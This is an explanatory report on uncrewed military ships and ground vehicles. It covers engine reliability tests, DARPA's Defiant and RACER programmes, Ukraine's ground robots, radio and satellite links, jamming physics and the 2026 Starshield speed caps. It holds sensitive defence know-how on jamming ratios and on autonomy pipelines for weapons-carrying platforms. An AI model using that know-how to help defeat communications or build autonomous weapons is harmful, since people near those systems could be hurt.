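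False alarms also do more harm on a ship with no crew. If a ship has 500 sensors and each raises a false alarm once in 10,000 hours, that adds up to 36 false alarms in a 30-day voyage. An engineer on board can check each one, but with nobody aboard, each could shut down a healthy engine. Designers therefore have good reason to require two different sensors to agree before an engine is shut down.

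### How much a spare engine helps

Engineers estimate the chance that a machine will last a voyage with the formula

R = exp(-t/MTBF)

where R is the probability of running for time t without a failure and MTBF is the mean time between failures. Take a voyage of 720 hours, or 30 days. An engine with an MTBF of 720 hours has only a 37% chance of finishing it (exp(-1) = 0.37). People often expect something nearer to half, but a few engines that run for a very long time pull the average up.

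A ship with two such engines, either of which can drive it alone, loses propulsion only if both fail. The probability of that is 0.63 × 0.63, or 0.40, so the ship finishes the voyage 60% of the time. For a ship with a single engine to finish 90% of the time, the engine's MTBF would have to be 720/0.105, or about 6,800 hours. The same reliability over a year at sea would require an MTBF of about 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years.

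The formula assumes that the engine is equally likely to fail in any hour, so it leaves out both early defects and wear. Wear is a serious omission on a long voyage without maintenance. The two-engine figure also assumes that both run from the start, that the survivor can take the whole load without strain, and that the switchover always works. (A spare that stays off until the ship needs it, and doesn't deteriorate while off, would raise the 60% to 74%.)

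The most doubtful assumption is that the engines fail independently. If both draw from one tank and there is water in the fuel, both will stop, probably within minutes of each other. A blocked seawater inlet or a bug in the control software can do the same. Suppose each engine has a 10% chance of failing during the voyage, and that one failure in ten comes from a cause that disables all the engines together:

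| Engines, of which one is enough | Chance of losing all propulsion, independent failures | With one failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |

In the last column, the third engine reduces the risk very little, and adding more engines would never bring it below about 1%. Separate fuel tanks and separate inlets would help more, as would engines of different makes, though the owner would then have to stock two sets of parts.

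### The 720 hours that Congress required

The length of that example voyage comes from American law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface and Undersea Vehicles* (2024), the congressional defence committees reviewed the Navy's budgets for fiscal years 2020 to 2022 and doubted that it was allowing enough time to develop the key technologies for large crewless ships. The ships would have been 200 to 300 feet long and carried missiles. The 2021 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law on defence policy, required the Navy to complete a 720-hour engine test before it began developing them. In a notice to engine makers, reprinted in SAM Daily (2021), the Navy asked for diesels or gas turbines that would help a ship "reliably operate autonomously for at least 720 hours".

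The test was strict about maintenance. After 100 hours of pre-testing, the engine had to run for 720 hours without a break, and nobody could adjust, service or repair it. Engineers would often change the oil or filters of a large diesel within that time. The first team passed in December 2023. Six had passed by the end of 2024, as Wilson reported in *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems* (2024). The equipment is listed in NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024), an announcement from the command that buys the Navy's ships:

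| Shipbuilder or contractor | Equipment that ran for 720 hours |
|---|---|
| Bollinger | Caterpillar 3512C diesel, 1,550 kW |
| Fincantieri Marinette Marine | Caterpillar 3516 propulsion diesel, 2,300 kW, with its oil and fuel systems |
| Gibbs & Cox | Cummins QSK95 diesel with an ABB generator |
| Huntington Ingalls | MTU 20V 4000 propulsion diesel |
| L3Harris | Cummins QSK60 propulsion diesel and QSM11 generator set |
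| Austal USA | MTU 8V4000 diesel |

NAVSEA concluded that propulsion systems are mature enough to power a crewless ship for 30 days without maintenance. One failure-free run per engine is weak evidence for that. By the formula above, an engine with an MTBF of 720 hours would pass a 30-day test 37% of the time, and one with an MTBF of 240 hours would pass 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that an engine has a 90% chance of lasting 30 days, a team would need 29 failure-free runs in a row. However, these engines are versions of commercial models with years of service, which gave the Navy some earlier evidence of their reliability.

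Austal's test lasted from 19 June to 5 September 2024, which is 78 days for a 30-day run. Pre-testing accounts for about four of the 48 extra days, and NAVSEA does not explain the rest. Setting up the equipment could account for them, or an earlier attempt might have stopped short.

An engine that passes its test is also only one part of a ship. If a voyage depends on 20 separate items, including pumps, switchboards and steering gear, and each has a 99% chance of lasting, the chance that all of them last is about 82%. Austal's engine ran at a truck-parts facility in Tooele, Utah, where it was not exposed to salt spray or the rolling of a ship.

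The Navy never got the ships that Congress was worried about. It postponed buying the first from fiscal 2025 to 2027, partly to allow for machinery testing. In 2025, according to a later Congressional Research Service report, *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)*, it merged the programme with the one for medium vessels, and in 2026 it cancelled the merged competition. The replacement trials required only the 26-hour run, and Gassler and Trinque did not mention the 720-hour test in their Senate testimony.

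### Defiant, a ship with no room for people

The Navy's engine tests measured how long existing machinery would run untouched. DARPA's No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme instead started with the design of the ship, on the rule that nobody would ever be aboard at sea, even during refuelling. The contractor Serco wrote software that generated millions of candidate designs, and from these it developed Defiant, which is 180 feet long and weighs 240 metric tons. The ship has no bunks, galley or passageways. Programme manager Greg Avicola described the hull as "no wider than she must be to fit the largest piece of hardware", in remarks published by DARPA (2025). He also said that Defiant could operate in sea state 5 (waves of roughly 2.5 to 4 metres) with no loss of performance.

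The drawback is that no engineer is aboard to make repairs, so Defiant's designers planned for equipment to break. DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022) calls the approach "graceful degradation," in which individual machines may fail over time but enough spare capacity remains for the ship to meet its full requirements, at 15 knots or more, after a year at sea. The design has generators spread around the ship, large batteries, and propellers driven from pods. In port, workers can replace whole modules using the equipment of an ordinary yacht yard.

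In May 2026 the generator maker Hyliion announced that the Navy's research office and DARPA had picked Defiant as a candidate to test four of its 200-kilowatt generators, according to Marine Technology News' *Hyliion USX-1 Defiant USV Chosen as Launch Platform* (2026). If each generator has a 90% chance of lasting the voyage and failures are independent, the chance that all four last is 66%, so a breakdown is more likely than on a ship with one large generator of the same reliability. But under the cube law, speed falls proportionally less than power. If all the power goes to propulsion, a 15-knot ship still makes 13.6 knots with three generators and 11.9 with two. The chance of keeping at least two is 99.6%.

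Defiant has operated at sea for much less time than it was designed to. Serco finished building the ship in February 2025, and it reached the Pacific on 4 September to begin what DARPA called an extended demonstration of endurance and reliability. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, Defiant sailed more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to Port Hueneme, California, in five days, at an average of about 9 knots. There it took on water through a refuelling hose with nobody aboard, though people on the supplying vessel handled their end of the hose. It then covered another 1,000 miles and reached Long Beach at the end of the month.

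DARPA had planned a three-month demonstration in 2022. Defiant stopped for about a week at Port Hueneme and was in Long Beach less than four weeks after reaching the ocean. It spent the winter there while engineers made several changes "to improve reliability and robustness". DARPA does not identify the changes or say whether anything had broken. The ship was back on the water in February 2026. On 27 March it was in final acceptance trials for improved navigation and machinery control software, and as of 22 November the log had no later entry.

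On 23 November, the boat company Arc announced that it would provide Defiant's power management and electrical systems, in a press release carried by Seapower Magazine as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026). Arc promises a direct-current network that finds and resolves its own faults, and high-voltage equipment that operators can start remotely, which used to require a technician on site. The system is a sensible addition to a crewless ship, but Arc is still developing it more than a year after Defiant first went to sea. Arc doesn't say in the release whether the new system replaces one that performed poorly.

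Arc also gives Defiant's endurance as up to 90 days, while DARPA's log gives up to a year. The shorter figure matches the three-month demonstration, so it may describe the trial rather than the limit of the design. DARPA has not reported a run of either length. A much smaller Navy boat, the T38 Devil Ray, recently spent 192 hours at sea off California with no crew and no escort, which Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) calls a record-setting autonomous mission. It went about 400 nautical miles out, held position for a long period and came back, so its engines probably had a fairly light load for much of that time. Even so, 192 hours is just over a quarter of the 720 hours that six sets of machinery ran for on land.

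## How ground vehicles drive themselves off-road

Endurance matters less on land than at sea, because a robot on a supply run works for hours rather than weeks, then returns to people who can repair it. But driving is harder. Water supports a hull wherever the chart shows enough depth, and the COLREGs let each vessel roughly predict what the others will do. A vehicle crossing a field has no lanes or traffic rules to follow, and the ground ahead may not bear its weight. Its sensors can mistake tall grass for a wall or miss a ditch. People are also much closer, since soldiers walk beside these vehicles or lie in the grass in front of them.

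Unlike a ship, a slow vehicle can stop within a few metres, so if its software cannot interpret the ground, the vehicle can halt and wait for help. That works in a trial, but a stationary vehicle near a front line is an easy target.

### From laser pulses to a path

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built a system called X-Racer that drives an off-road buggy at up to 15 metres per second (34 mph) without GPS or a detailed map. Frey, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *RoadRunner*, describe how it works:

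1. Three laser scanners measure distances by timing the reflections of their pulses, while four cameras take pictures. A neural network labels the parts of each picture as trail, rock, vegetation and so on.
2. The software attaches these labels to the laser points and collects them in a grid of 20-centimetre cubes, which covers 100 by 100 metres around the vehicle.
3. It estimates the height of the ground in each column of cubes, including ground under plants. It can ignore branches more than 2.5 metres up, so the vehicle can drive beneath trees.
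4. It gives each 20-centimetre square of ground a risk score from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), based on slope, roughness, obstacles and drops.
5. Thirty times a second, a planner works out a drive for the next five seconds. It rules out rolling over or hitting something, and trades speed against the remaining risk and the smoothness of the path.

X-Racer's risk score, called conditional value at risk, gives extra weight to bad outcomes by averaging over only the worst cases. If a patch of ground has a 5% chance of hiding a rock that would wreck a wheel (a risk of 1) and is otherwise harmless (a risk of 0), its average risk is only 0.05. Over the worst tenth of cases, the patch scores 0.5, because half of them involve the rock. Engineers can choose a more cautious setting, but in *STEP* (2023), which used a similar score, cautious settings heavily penalized all unknown ground, and a vehicle that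 avoids everything it has not seen may find no route.

X-Racer takes about half a second to turn sensor data into a risk map, and a vehicle at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for loose ground, it needs another 28 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second the total stopping distance is 60 metres, but the map reaches only 50 metres ahead. Frey and colleagues trained a neural network on the more complete maps that X-Racer produced once the vehicle had driven closer, and the network predicts the risk map in 0.14 seconds. This shortens the stopping distance at 20 metres per second by about 7 metres, so braking still accounts for most of it. The one-fifth-scale truck in *AlphaTruck* (2026) is limited to about 10 metres per second, because at higher speeds its motion smears the sensor readings and the sensing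 range leaves too little time to react.

Speed also changes what counts as an obstacle. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes a planner that sets the penalty for crossing each patch of ground according to speed, so it steers around trees at any speed but slows to drive over a kerb.

### When tall grass counts as a wall

A simpler system from a French military AI laboratory shows how vegetation can mislead a planner. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (Marsal, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system turns the laser points upside down, drops a simulated cloth onto them and treats the cloth as the ground. The system marks anything more than 30 centimetres above the cloth as an obstacle. The A* route-finding algorithm then looks for the lowest-penalty path around the obstacles.

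Suppose the goal is 20 metres straight ahead. Halfway there, a strip of soft grass 60 centimetres tall and 2 metres deep crosses the route and extends 15 metres to either side. Open ground costs 1 per metre. The way around the end of the strip is 37 metres long, ignoring the vehicle's width. The direct route has 18 metres of open ground and 2 metres of grass, so the choice depends on the price of grass:

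| How the software treats the grass | Cost straight through | Cost around | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, because it is over 30 cm | Forbidden | 37 | Around |
| Risky plants, 12 per metre | 42 | 37 | Around |
| Soft plants, 3 per metre | 24 | 37 | Through |
| Price corrected after driving through, 1.1 per metre | 20.2 | 37 | Through |

With the 30-centimetre rule, the vehicle drives almost twice as far as it needs to, and if the strip of grass crossed the whole field, the vehicle would find no route. Raising the threshold to 70 centimetres would let it drive through the grass, but it would also drive into 50-centimetre rocks. Even the 30-centimetre threshold isn't always safe, since a soldier lying flat can be less than 30 centimetres high.

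The corrected price in the last row comes from wheel slip, the share of the wheels' rolling that does not move the vehicle forward:

s = 1 - (distance moved)/(distance rolled)

If the wheels roll 2.2 metres to move the vehicle 2 metres across grass, slip is 9%. One simple rule sets the ground's difficulty score at 1/(1 - s), where s is slip as a fraction. This gives 1.1 for the grass and 5 for mud where slip is 80%. The software can then apply each score to other ground that looks the same. But the vehicle has to drive onto the ground to measure slip, and a deep enough bog will trap it.

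Another approach is to learn from human drivers which ground the planner should prefer. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *TravSUITE*, compare the planner's route with the one an expert drove, then lower the penalty on ground the expert used and raise it on ground that only the planner chose. Their network also predicts the parts of the map that the sensors could not see. They report up to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% faster driving in tests on a real vehicle. Some of the team work for Field AI, an off-road autonomy company, so this is partly a developer's claim about its own technology.

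Marsal and colleagues' results suggest that rough ground makes it harder for a robot to reach its goal. With a laser scanner and the settings used on the real robot, the simulated robot succeeded in 24 of 30 runs on flat ground with boxes, 22 of 30 among trees and rocks, and 12 of 30 once they added slopes and tall grass. Because they added both at once, it is unclear how much of the drop was due to the grass. On real ground with obstacles placed for the test, all nine runs with the laser succeeded, as did all nine with a camera instead. The camera version matters to armies because a laser scanner is easier for an enemy to detect.

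### Ditches, dust and the far side of the hill

A ditch is hard to detect from a distance because a vehicle's sensor views it at a shallow angle. If a scanner is 2 metres above the ground and 20 metres from a ditch 1 metre wide, the beam that just clears the near edge hits the far wall only 10 centimetres down (1 × 2/20), however deep the ditch is. From 5 metres away, the beam reaches 40 centimetres down, but a fast vehicle can no longer stop in time.

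To detect holes, the software has to look for missing laser reflections. The method in *STEP* treats a gap in the reflections as a hole only if nothing blocks the view and the beams should have covered that spot. Deep water also leaves gaps, but the few reflections around them are weak, so the software can distinguish water from holes.

Software written for paved roads works poorly off-road. In the field work for *Autoware in Construction* (2026), engineers adapted a road-driving package to rough ground. The software misclassified uneven ground as obstacles with one group of settings and small rocks as ground with another. The engineers also had to filter out laser reflections from dust.

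Onboard sensors cannot detect a river behind the next hill, so a vehicle may follow a promising valley to a dead end. Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, also use satellite images, aerial laser scans and maps. On seven routes at two sites, this cut operator interventions by about 85% compared with planning from nearby ground alone. The gain would probably be smaller on a battlefield, where new craters and mines make overhead data outdated.

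### DARPA's RACER trials

DARPA began its RACER programme in 2021 to develop software that could drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road. In March 2023, at Fort Irwin, California, teams completed more than 55 driverless runs of about 4 to 11 miles at up to 25 mph, according to Army Technology's *DARPA’s uncrewed combat RACER completes first off-road test*. The trials included the programme's first runs with nobody aboard, although a safety operator followed in a chase vehicle.

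Late that year the teams moved to Texas, to ground they had never driven on or seen data from. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports that they completed over 30 runs of 3 to 10 miles, more than 150 miles in total, at up to 30 mph, with equivalent results at night. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also covered over 30 miles, but it followed a set route.

DARPA wanted fewer interventions as speeds rose, but its announcement of the Texas results did not give the number of interventions or failed runs. Even with no interventions in those 150 miles, the true rate could be as high as one every 50 miles, at 95% confidence. The trials show that the software could cross difficult ground at useful speeds, but not how often people had to intervene.

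Soldiers tried the vehicles in late 2025, as the programme was ending. Army engineers at Fort Hood paired the 12-ton vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a lane through a minefield. A month later, a cavalry regiment sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a live exercise. In DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026), programme manager Stuart Young said retraining the software for new terrain now takes a day instead of weeks. He gave no speeds or intervention rates for these exercises. He also encouraged private equity firms to invest in the technology.

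Field AI and Overland AI both grew out of RACER research. In September 2025, the Army awarded Overland AI, Forterra and Scout AI a total of about $15.5 million to make its infantry squad vehicles drive themselves, with prototypes due in May 2026, according to Taylor (2025), *Army selects three companies for UxS autonomy integration on infantry squad vehicles*.

### Ukraine's ground robots

Ukraine uses ground robots in far greater numbers, but people still drive most of them. The Defence Ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reported that the vast majority were supply runs. Small Russian attack drones have made this work too dangerous for ordinary vehicles near the front. Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026) reported that the ministry planned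 to deploy 25,000 robots in the first half of 2026, more than double the 2025 total.

These official figures are biased. Units earn points for each successful mission they log and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to count generously. The figures also leave out the robots that never arrived, because they count only successes.

Soldiers from a National Guard regiment estimated that robots carry out at most 0.3% of all medical evacuations, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026).

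The same regiment claimed a world first in November 2026, when one of its robots drove nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without operator intervention. If that was a first, remote driving must have been the norm until then. The soldiers had already made a 3D model of the route with a laser scanner, which makes the task easier than crossing unknown ground as the RACER vehicles did.

Mines, ambushes by attack drones and failures of the satellite link all stop these robots. The camera sits close to the ground, so the operator has a poor view and often needs a drone overhead to see what lies ahead. But ground robots are harder to jam than flying ones, according to *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026).

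The evidence for robots in combat is thinner. Kirichenko relays Ukrainian officers' claim that a remote-controlled robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days in late 2025. It needed maintenance and ammunition every 48 hours. In April 2026, President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured an enemy position without infantry.

Russian sources claim that Russian drones stopped a larger attack near Lyman in late October 2026, in which 28 robots carried grenade launchers or explosives. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026). If the account is accurate, large groups of robots are as exposed to cheap drones as the trucks they replace.

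### The US Army cancels one robot and plans many

The US Army started its Robotic Combat Vehicle programme in 2019 with light, medium and heavy versions. It wanted the heavy version, at 20 to 30 tons, to be as survivable as a crewed tank. According to *Is the Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?*, the Army had narrowed the plan to the light version by 2023, and four companies built prototypes of it. In March 2025, Breaking Defense's *Army taps Textron’s Ripsaw M3 for Robotic Combat Vehicle program, sources say* reported that Textron had won. The Army cancelled the programme two months later.

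The Army moved away from the RCV because of its complexity and rising costs, according to IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy*. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* adds that attack drones had made expensive ground vehicles less survivable, so the Army turned to cheaper ones it could afford to lose. By August 2025, it was pursuing a replacement with a price cap of $650,000 per vehicle.

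On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a new command for autonomous systems and a single office to buy them. The priorities in his memo include fielding autonomous combat vehicles, minefield-breaching systems and reconnaissance systems by the end of fiscal 2028, in September 2028. He also directed planners to work out how such systems would fit into armour and engineer units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026).

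Two of the planned experiments continue work that soldiers began with the RACER vehicles. III Corps will test an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company, and V Corps will test an autonomous breaching company (MeriTalk, *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing*, 2026). In a separate project, closer to what Ukraine does every day, the Army chose six vendors in August to build prototype robots that would resupply infantry and evacuate the wounded (John, *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations*, 2026). The Army's spokesman had nothing to add to the press release when Defense News asked how the Army would pay for the October changes.

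## Radio, satellite and underwater links, and the AI that manages them

Remote operators drive most of Ukraine's ground robots, so a failed link can stop them. A crewless boat with good autonomy software depends less on the link for steering, but without one nobody can change its mission or approve a shot. The physics of the link is the first limit on how much an operator can see and how soon an order arrives.

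Radio waves at the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits their range. For antennas h₁ and h₂ metres above the water, the limit in kilometres is about

d = 4.1(√h₁ + √h₂)

A boat with its antenna 3 metres above the water can reach an antenna 25 metres up a ship's mast from about 28 km away. Two such boats lose contact with each other at 14 km. A drone circling at 1,000 metres can relay the boat's signal from up to 137 km away. In a relay network, often called a mesh, every platform passes on messages for the others. A relay that receives and repeats on one channel halves the data rate, because it cannot do both at once.

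Satellite links can reach beyond the horizon but may add delay. Geostationary satellites orbit 36,000 km up, so a message takes about a quarter of a second to go up and down, and an operator waits half a second to see the effect of moving a joystick. SpaceX's Starlink internet service uses satellites about 550 km up, and its delay is barely noticeable.

Seawater absorbs these radio waves almost immediately, so a submerged vehicle has to communicate by sound. Sound travels through water at about 1,500 metres a second, so it takes about 6.7 seconds to cover 10 km. A message and its reply over that distance take about 13.3 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 10 knots travels nearly 70 metres.

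These are typical figures, and individual systems vary widely:

| Link | Range | Data rate | One-way delay | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line-of-sight radio | 10 to 30 km between boats and ships | Up to tens of Mbit/s | Under a millisecond, plus processing | Easy for any receiver in view, harder with a narrow beam |
| Relay network | Tens of km more for each relay, over 100 km with an aircraft | Falls with each relay | Milliseconds per relay, more for video | Every relay is another transmitter to find |
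| Low-orbit satellite | Almost worldwide, where the company offers service | Roughly 10 to 40 Mbit/s upwards from one terminal | 10 to 30 milliseconds | Hard from the surface, because the beam points up |
| Geostationary satellite | Most of the world except the poles | Kilobits to tens of Mbit/s | About 0.25 seconds | Hard from the surface |
| Underwater sound | A few km to tens of km | A few kbit/s, often less | 0.67 seconds per km | Easy for anyone with a suitable underwater microphone |

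*World Models for Ocean Engineering* (Dokkar, Clua and colleagues, 2026) describes satellite links as costly and low-bandwidth, and underwater communication as highly constrained. Its description of satellite links fits older services better than Starlink, and that difference explains much of what navies have done since Starlink became available.

### Sending pictures or sending conclusions

Suppose 24 boats each send four video streams of 3 Mbit/s to a control station. Together they need 24 × 4 × 3 = 288 Mbit/s. Now suppose software on each boat analyzes the video and sends only tracks, at 100 tracks a second and 50 bytes (400 bits) per track. The 24 boats then need 24 × 100 × 400 = 960,000 bits a second, or about 1 Mbit/s, which is 1/300 of what the video streams need.

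Underwater, sending video is hardly an option. At 1 kbit/s, a single track takes 0.4 seconds to send, while one second of that video would take 50 minutes.

Sending tracks instead of video saves bandwidth, but an operator who receives only tracks cannot check them. For a track that reads "small craft, 12 knots, probably hostile", the video might have shown people waving, fishing nets or a white flag, but a 50-byte message has no field for those. If the software merges two boats into one, the operator sees one boat, and if it misses a boat, nothing on the screen reveals the omission. When Christensen and colleagues' models mistook a diver flag for a buoy, an operator who received only the word "buoy" would have had no reason to question it.

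A probability attached to each track helps a little, but the same software that made the error also calculates the probability. A human who approves a shot based on such a report is formally in the loop but has no evidence independent of the software's description of the target.

As a compromise, each boat could also send one 50-kilobyte still picture every ten seconds, which would add only about 1 Mbit/s for all 24 boats. An operator could ask for a picture of whichever track matters most. This would restore some independent evidence, although a still doesn't show how a boat has behaved over the last minute, and the operator must know which track to ask about.

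### How jamming works, and what resists it

A jammer has to drown the signal at the receiver. In open space, with similar antennas, the jamming is stronger than the signal by

J/S = (P_J/P_S) × (d_S/d_J)²

where P_J and P_S are the powers of the jammer and of the friendly transmitter, and d_J and d_S are their distances from the receiver. If a boat is 20 km from its control ship and 10 km from a jammer of equal power, the jamming at the boat is four times as strong as the ship's orders.

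The ship may still receive the boat's reports. If the jammer is 30 km from the ship, the jamming there is only 0.44 times as strong as the boat's signal. The operator could then be watching live pictures from a boat that no longer receives orders. Unless the boat also acknowledges each command, the operator cannot be sure of being able to stop it.

Radios resist jamming in two main ways, and neither needs AI. First, they can hop between channels in a secret sequence. A jammer that spreads its power over 100 channels has only a hundredth of it on each, which cuts the ratio in the example from 4 to 0.04. If it concentrates on one channel, it spoils about 1% of the transmissions. Second, radios can send data more slowly, which puts more energy into each bit at a given power. A boat that switches from video at 12 Mbit/s to tracks at 40 kbit/s puts 300 times as much energy into each bit, so a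 jammer would need 300 times the power, or would have to come about 17 times closer, to have the same effect. Under jamming, the operator therefore loses the video before the tracks, and can't use it to check them when they would most like to.

### What AI does in the network

Software can manage these choices faster than a radio operator, and on a crewless boat it has to. It does four jobs.

The first is finding free spectrum. The radio measures the energy in each slice of the band and compares it with the expected noise. A neural network trained on recorded signals can then sort the detected signals into radar, phones, friendly radios and jamming. A boat senses only its own surroundings, so a channel that is quiet there may be crowded at the ship 28 km away. Both ends therefore have to compare measurements.

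Next, the software picks a link. It might rate each one by speed, delay, cost and risk of detection, then send urgent orders by radio and hold routine engine data until a satellite is available.

Learning could help most with changing frequency under jamming. A simple learner keeps a score for each channel, near 1 if messages usually arrive and near 0 if they don't, and after each attempt moves the score a tenth of the way towards the result. After three failures, a channel's score falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.66, so the radio switches to another channel with a score of 0.7. It also has to try its poorer channels now and then to find out whether any have recovered. An enemy who understands the rule can exploit it, for example by briefly jamming the best channels to push the radio onto worse ones, so designers add some randomness.

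The fourth job is ranking messages. Suppose a link falls to 10 kbit/s while a 400-bit collision warning is waiting behind one second of video. The warning would wait five minutes if messages were sent in order of arrival, but it takes only 0.04 seconds to send if the software puts it first. That ranking is easy, but harder cases are common. If the software gives a low rank to a report of a contact it cannot classify, the operator may not hear of the contact until it no longer matters. The ranking rule largely determines what people know when a link is slow, so it deserves the same scrutiny as the rules for weapons.

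Much of the American work has taken the form of contests and calls for products. In DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge, which a University of Florida team won in 2019, rival radio networks shared a band without frequencies assigned in advance. The contest ran on an emulator, which imitates radio paths in a laboratory, so it did not test antennas on a rolling boat. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, held a pitch event for AI that senses spectrum, with $50,000 in prizes, according to National Security Innovation Network's *DIU Presents* (2025). Defense Daily's *DIU Seeks Commercial Solutions For sUAS To Operate Amid Electromagnetic Interference* reports that the unit encouraged bidders to offer several communication paths for small drones under jamming. It had picked three companies for similar work by August 2024, according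 to Defense Innovation Unit's *Three Companies Selected To Provide Solutions to the Problem of Communications* (2024). Prizes and prototype contracts reward promising designs but do not measure how many messages get through under jamming.

### Spectrum Strike automates permission to transmit

ExecutiveGov describes Project Spectrum Strike as AI-enabled software that automates coordinating and approving the federal government's radio use and keeping users from interfering with each other. In a memo of 28 September 2026 on faster approval of counter-drone equipment, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon's chief information officer to support the project.

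The contract notice *Project Spectrum Strike Prize Challenge* lists the project as a Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) competition. It appears to be the automated spectrum management software challenge that DIU opened on 27 April 2026 and closed on 16 June, with the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and four civilian agencies as partners. Govly's *Automated Spectrum Management Software Challenge (DIU)* (2026) lists an AI-driven dashboard among the required features. DIU also asked for software that makes a first check of whether a request can be authorised in the United States or abroad, models how terrain and clutter weaken a signal, adds up the interference from many transmitters, and exchanges data with existing federal databases.

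This would help a navy that wants to test 24 boats off California next month and needs frequencies that don't disturb air traffic, but it wouldn't help a boat under attack, because an enemy can jam frequencies without permission.

### Two dozen boats adrift off California

The best-documented failures of links to crewless boats involve Starlink, a commercial satellite network. In April 2025 the US Navy tested crewless boats together with flying drones in California, and the Starlink connection was unreliable because controlling several systems at once used so much data. "Starlink reliance exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load," according to a Navy safety report reviewed by Reuters and covered in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). The report also faulted radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat.

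Terminals in one area share the capacity of the satellites overhead, so each extra boat can slow the others' connections. A test with one boat would not have revealed this. The Navy can reduce the problem by having boats send tracks and occasional still images, which load the network far less than streaming video.

More disruptions followed that summer, as connections dropped intermittently for reasons that were not immediately clear. In August, a worldwide Starlink outage hit millions of users, left two dozen crewless boats bobbing off the coast and stopped the test for almost an hour. Navy officials realised that Starlink was a single point of failure. A second Starlink terminal on each boat would not have helped, because both terminals would have relied on the same network.

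The April problem came from ordinary use and the August one from a fault in a civilian network, so these boats can lose contact without any enemy action. Marine Link names BlackSea and Saronic among the makers whose boats use Starlink. Neither the Navy nor SpaceX answered Reuters's questions.

### The speed limit over Ukraine

A speed limit on terminals, rather than a blackout, disrupted satellite links in Ukraine in October 2026. It affected Starshield, a more heavily encrypted military service that SpaceX provides under US government contracts and that runs over Starlink satellites in Ukraine. During the night before 14 October, Starshield terminals began losing their connection when they moved faster than 100 miles (about 160 km) per hour. Ukrainian forces had no warning, according to h.ua's *SpaceX обмежила швидкість Starlink для ЗСУ* (2026). One corps reported that the link could drop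 for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, during which a drone travels up to 670 metres with nobody in control.

The limit lasted ten days. Ukraine's Defence Ministry announced on 15 October that the system was working again, as Meduza's *Ukrainian troops lost Starlink access for a day* (2026) reported, but the announcement was premature. On 24 October the ministry recorded stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink satellite access is fully back after weeklong disruption* (2026).

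The 161 km/h cap then returned, and drone units have reported it since 10 November. Zoria (2026) noted in *The 161 km/h cap is back on Ukraine's Starshield links* that nobody in Washington would say who had ordered the first cap. Two military sources told the Kyiv Independent on 27 November that the cap applied only over territory Russia occupies. In early December Ukraine's foreign minister said limits continued, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had checked and the system was functioning. Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine* points out that Rubio did not specify which terminals or uses he had checked, so both statements could be true.

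**Who ordered it.** Accounts of the October order conflict:

| Source | Account |
|---|---|
| Unnamed officials and others, in the Wall Street Journal and on CBS | Musk decided on the limit |
| Unnamed sources, in Reuters | The order came from inside the White House |
| Musk | The US military and ultimately the president decide on any Starshield limits |
| President Trump | "I didn't do that" |
| Hegseth | The Pentagon gave no directive |

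A source in the Journal's report, carried in Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine*, claims that Musk talked to Trump before imposing the cap. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* describes several conversations between Musk and administration officials beforehand. Banco and Slattery (2026), in *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, give Reuters' account, in which the order came from inside the White House. The two versions could both be true if somebody in the White House wanted the limit and Musk carried it out.

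Musk later wrote that SpaceX had closed a "loophole" through which Ukraine used the civilian service for lethal attacks, according to 24 Chasa's *Пентагонът отказа разследване на прекъсванията на Starlink и Starshield в Украйна*. This explains little, because h.ua reported that the new limit did not apply to civilian terminals. In November SpaceX blamed technical issues, according to RBC-Ukraine's *SpaceX explains Starshield speed restrictions imposed on Ukraine*, and President Zelensky replied that he did not believe it.

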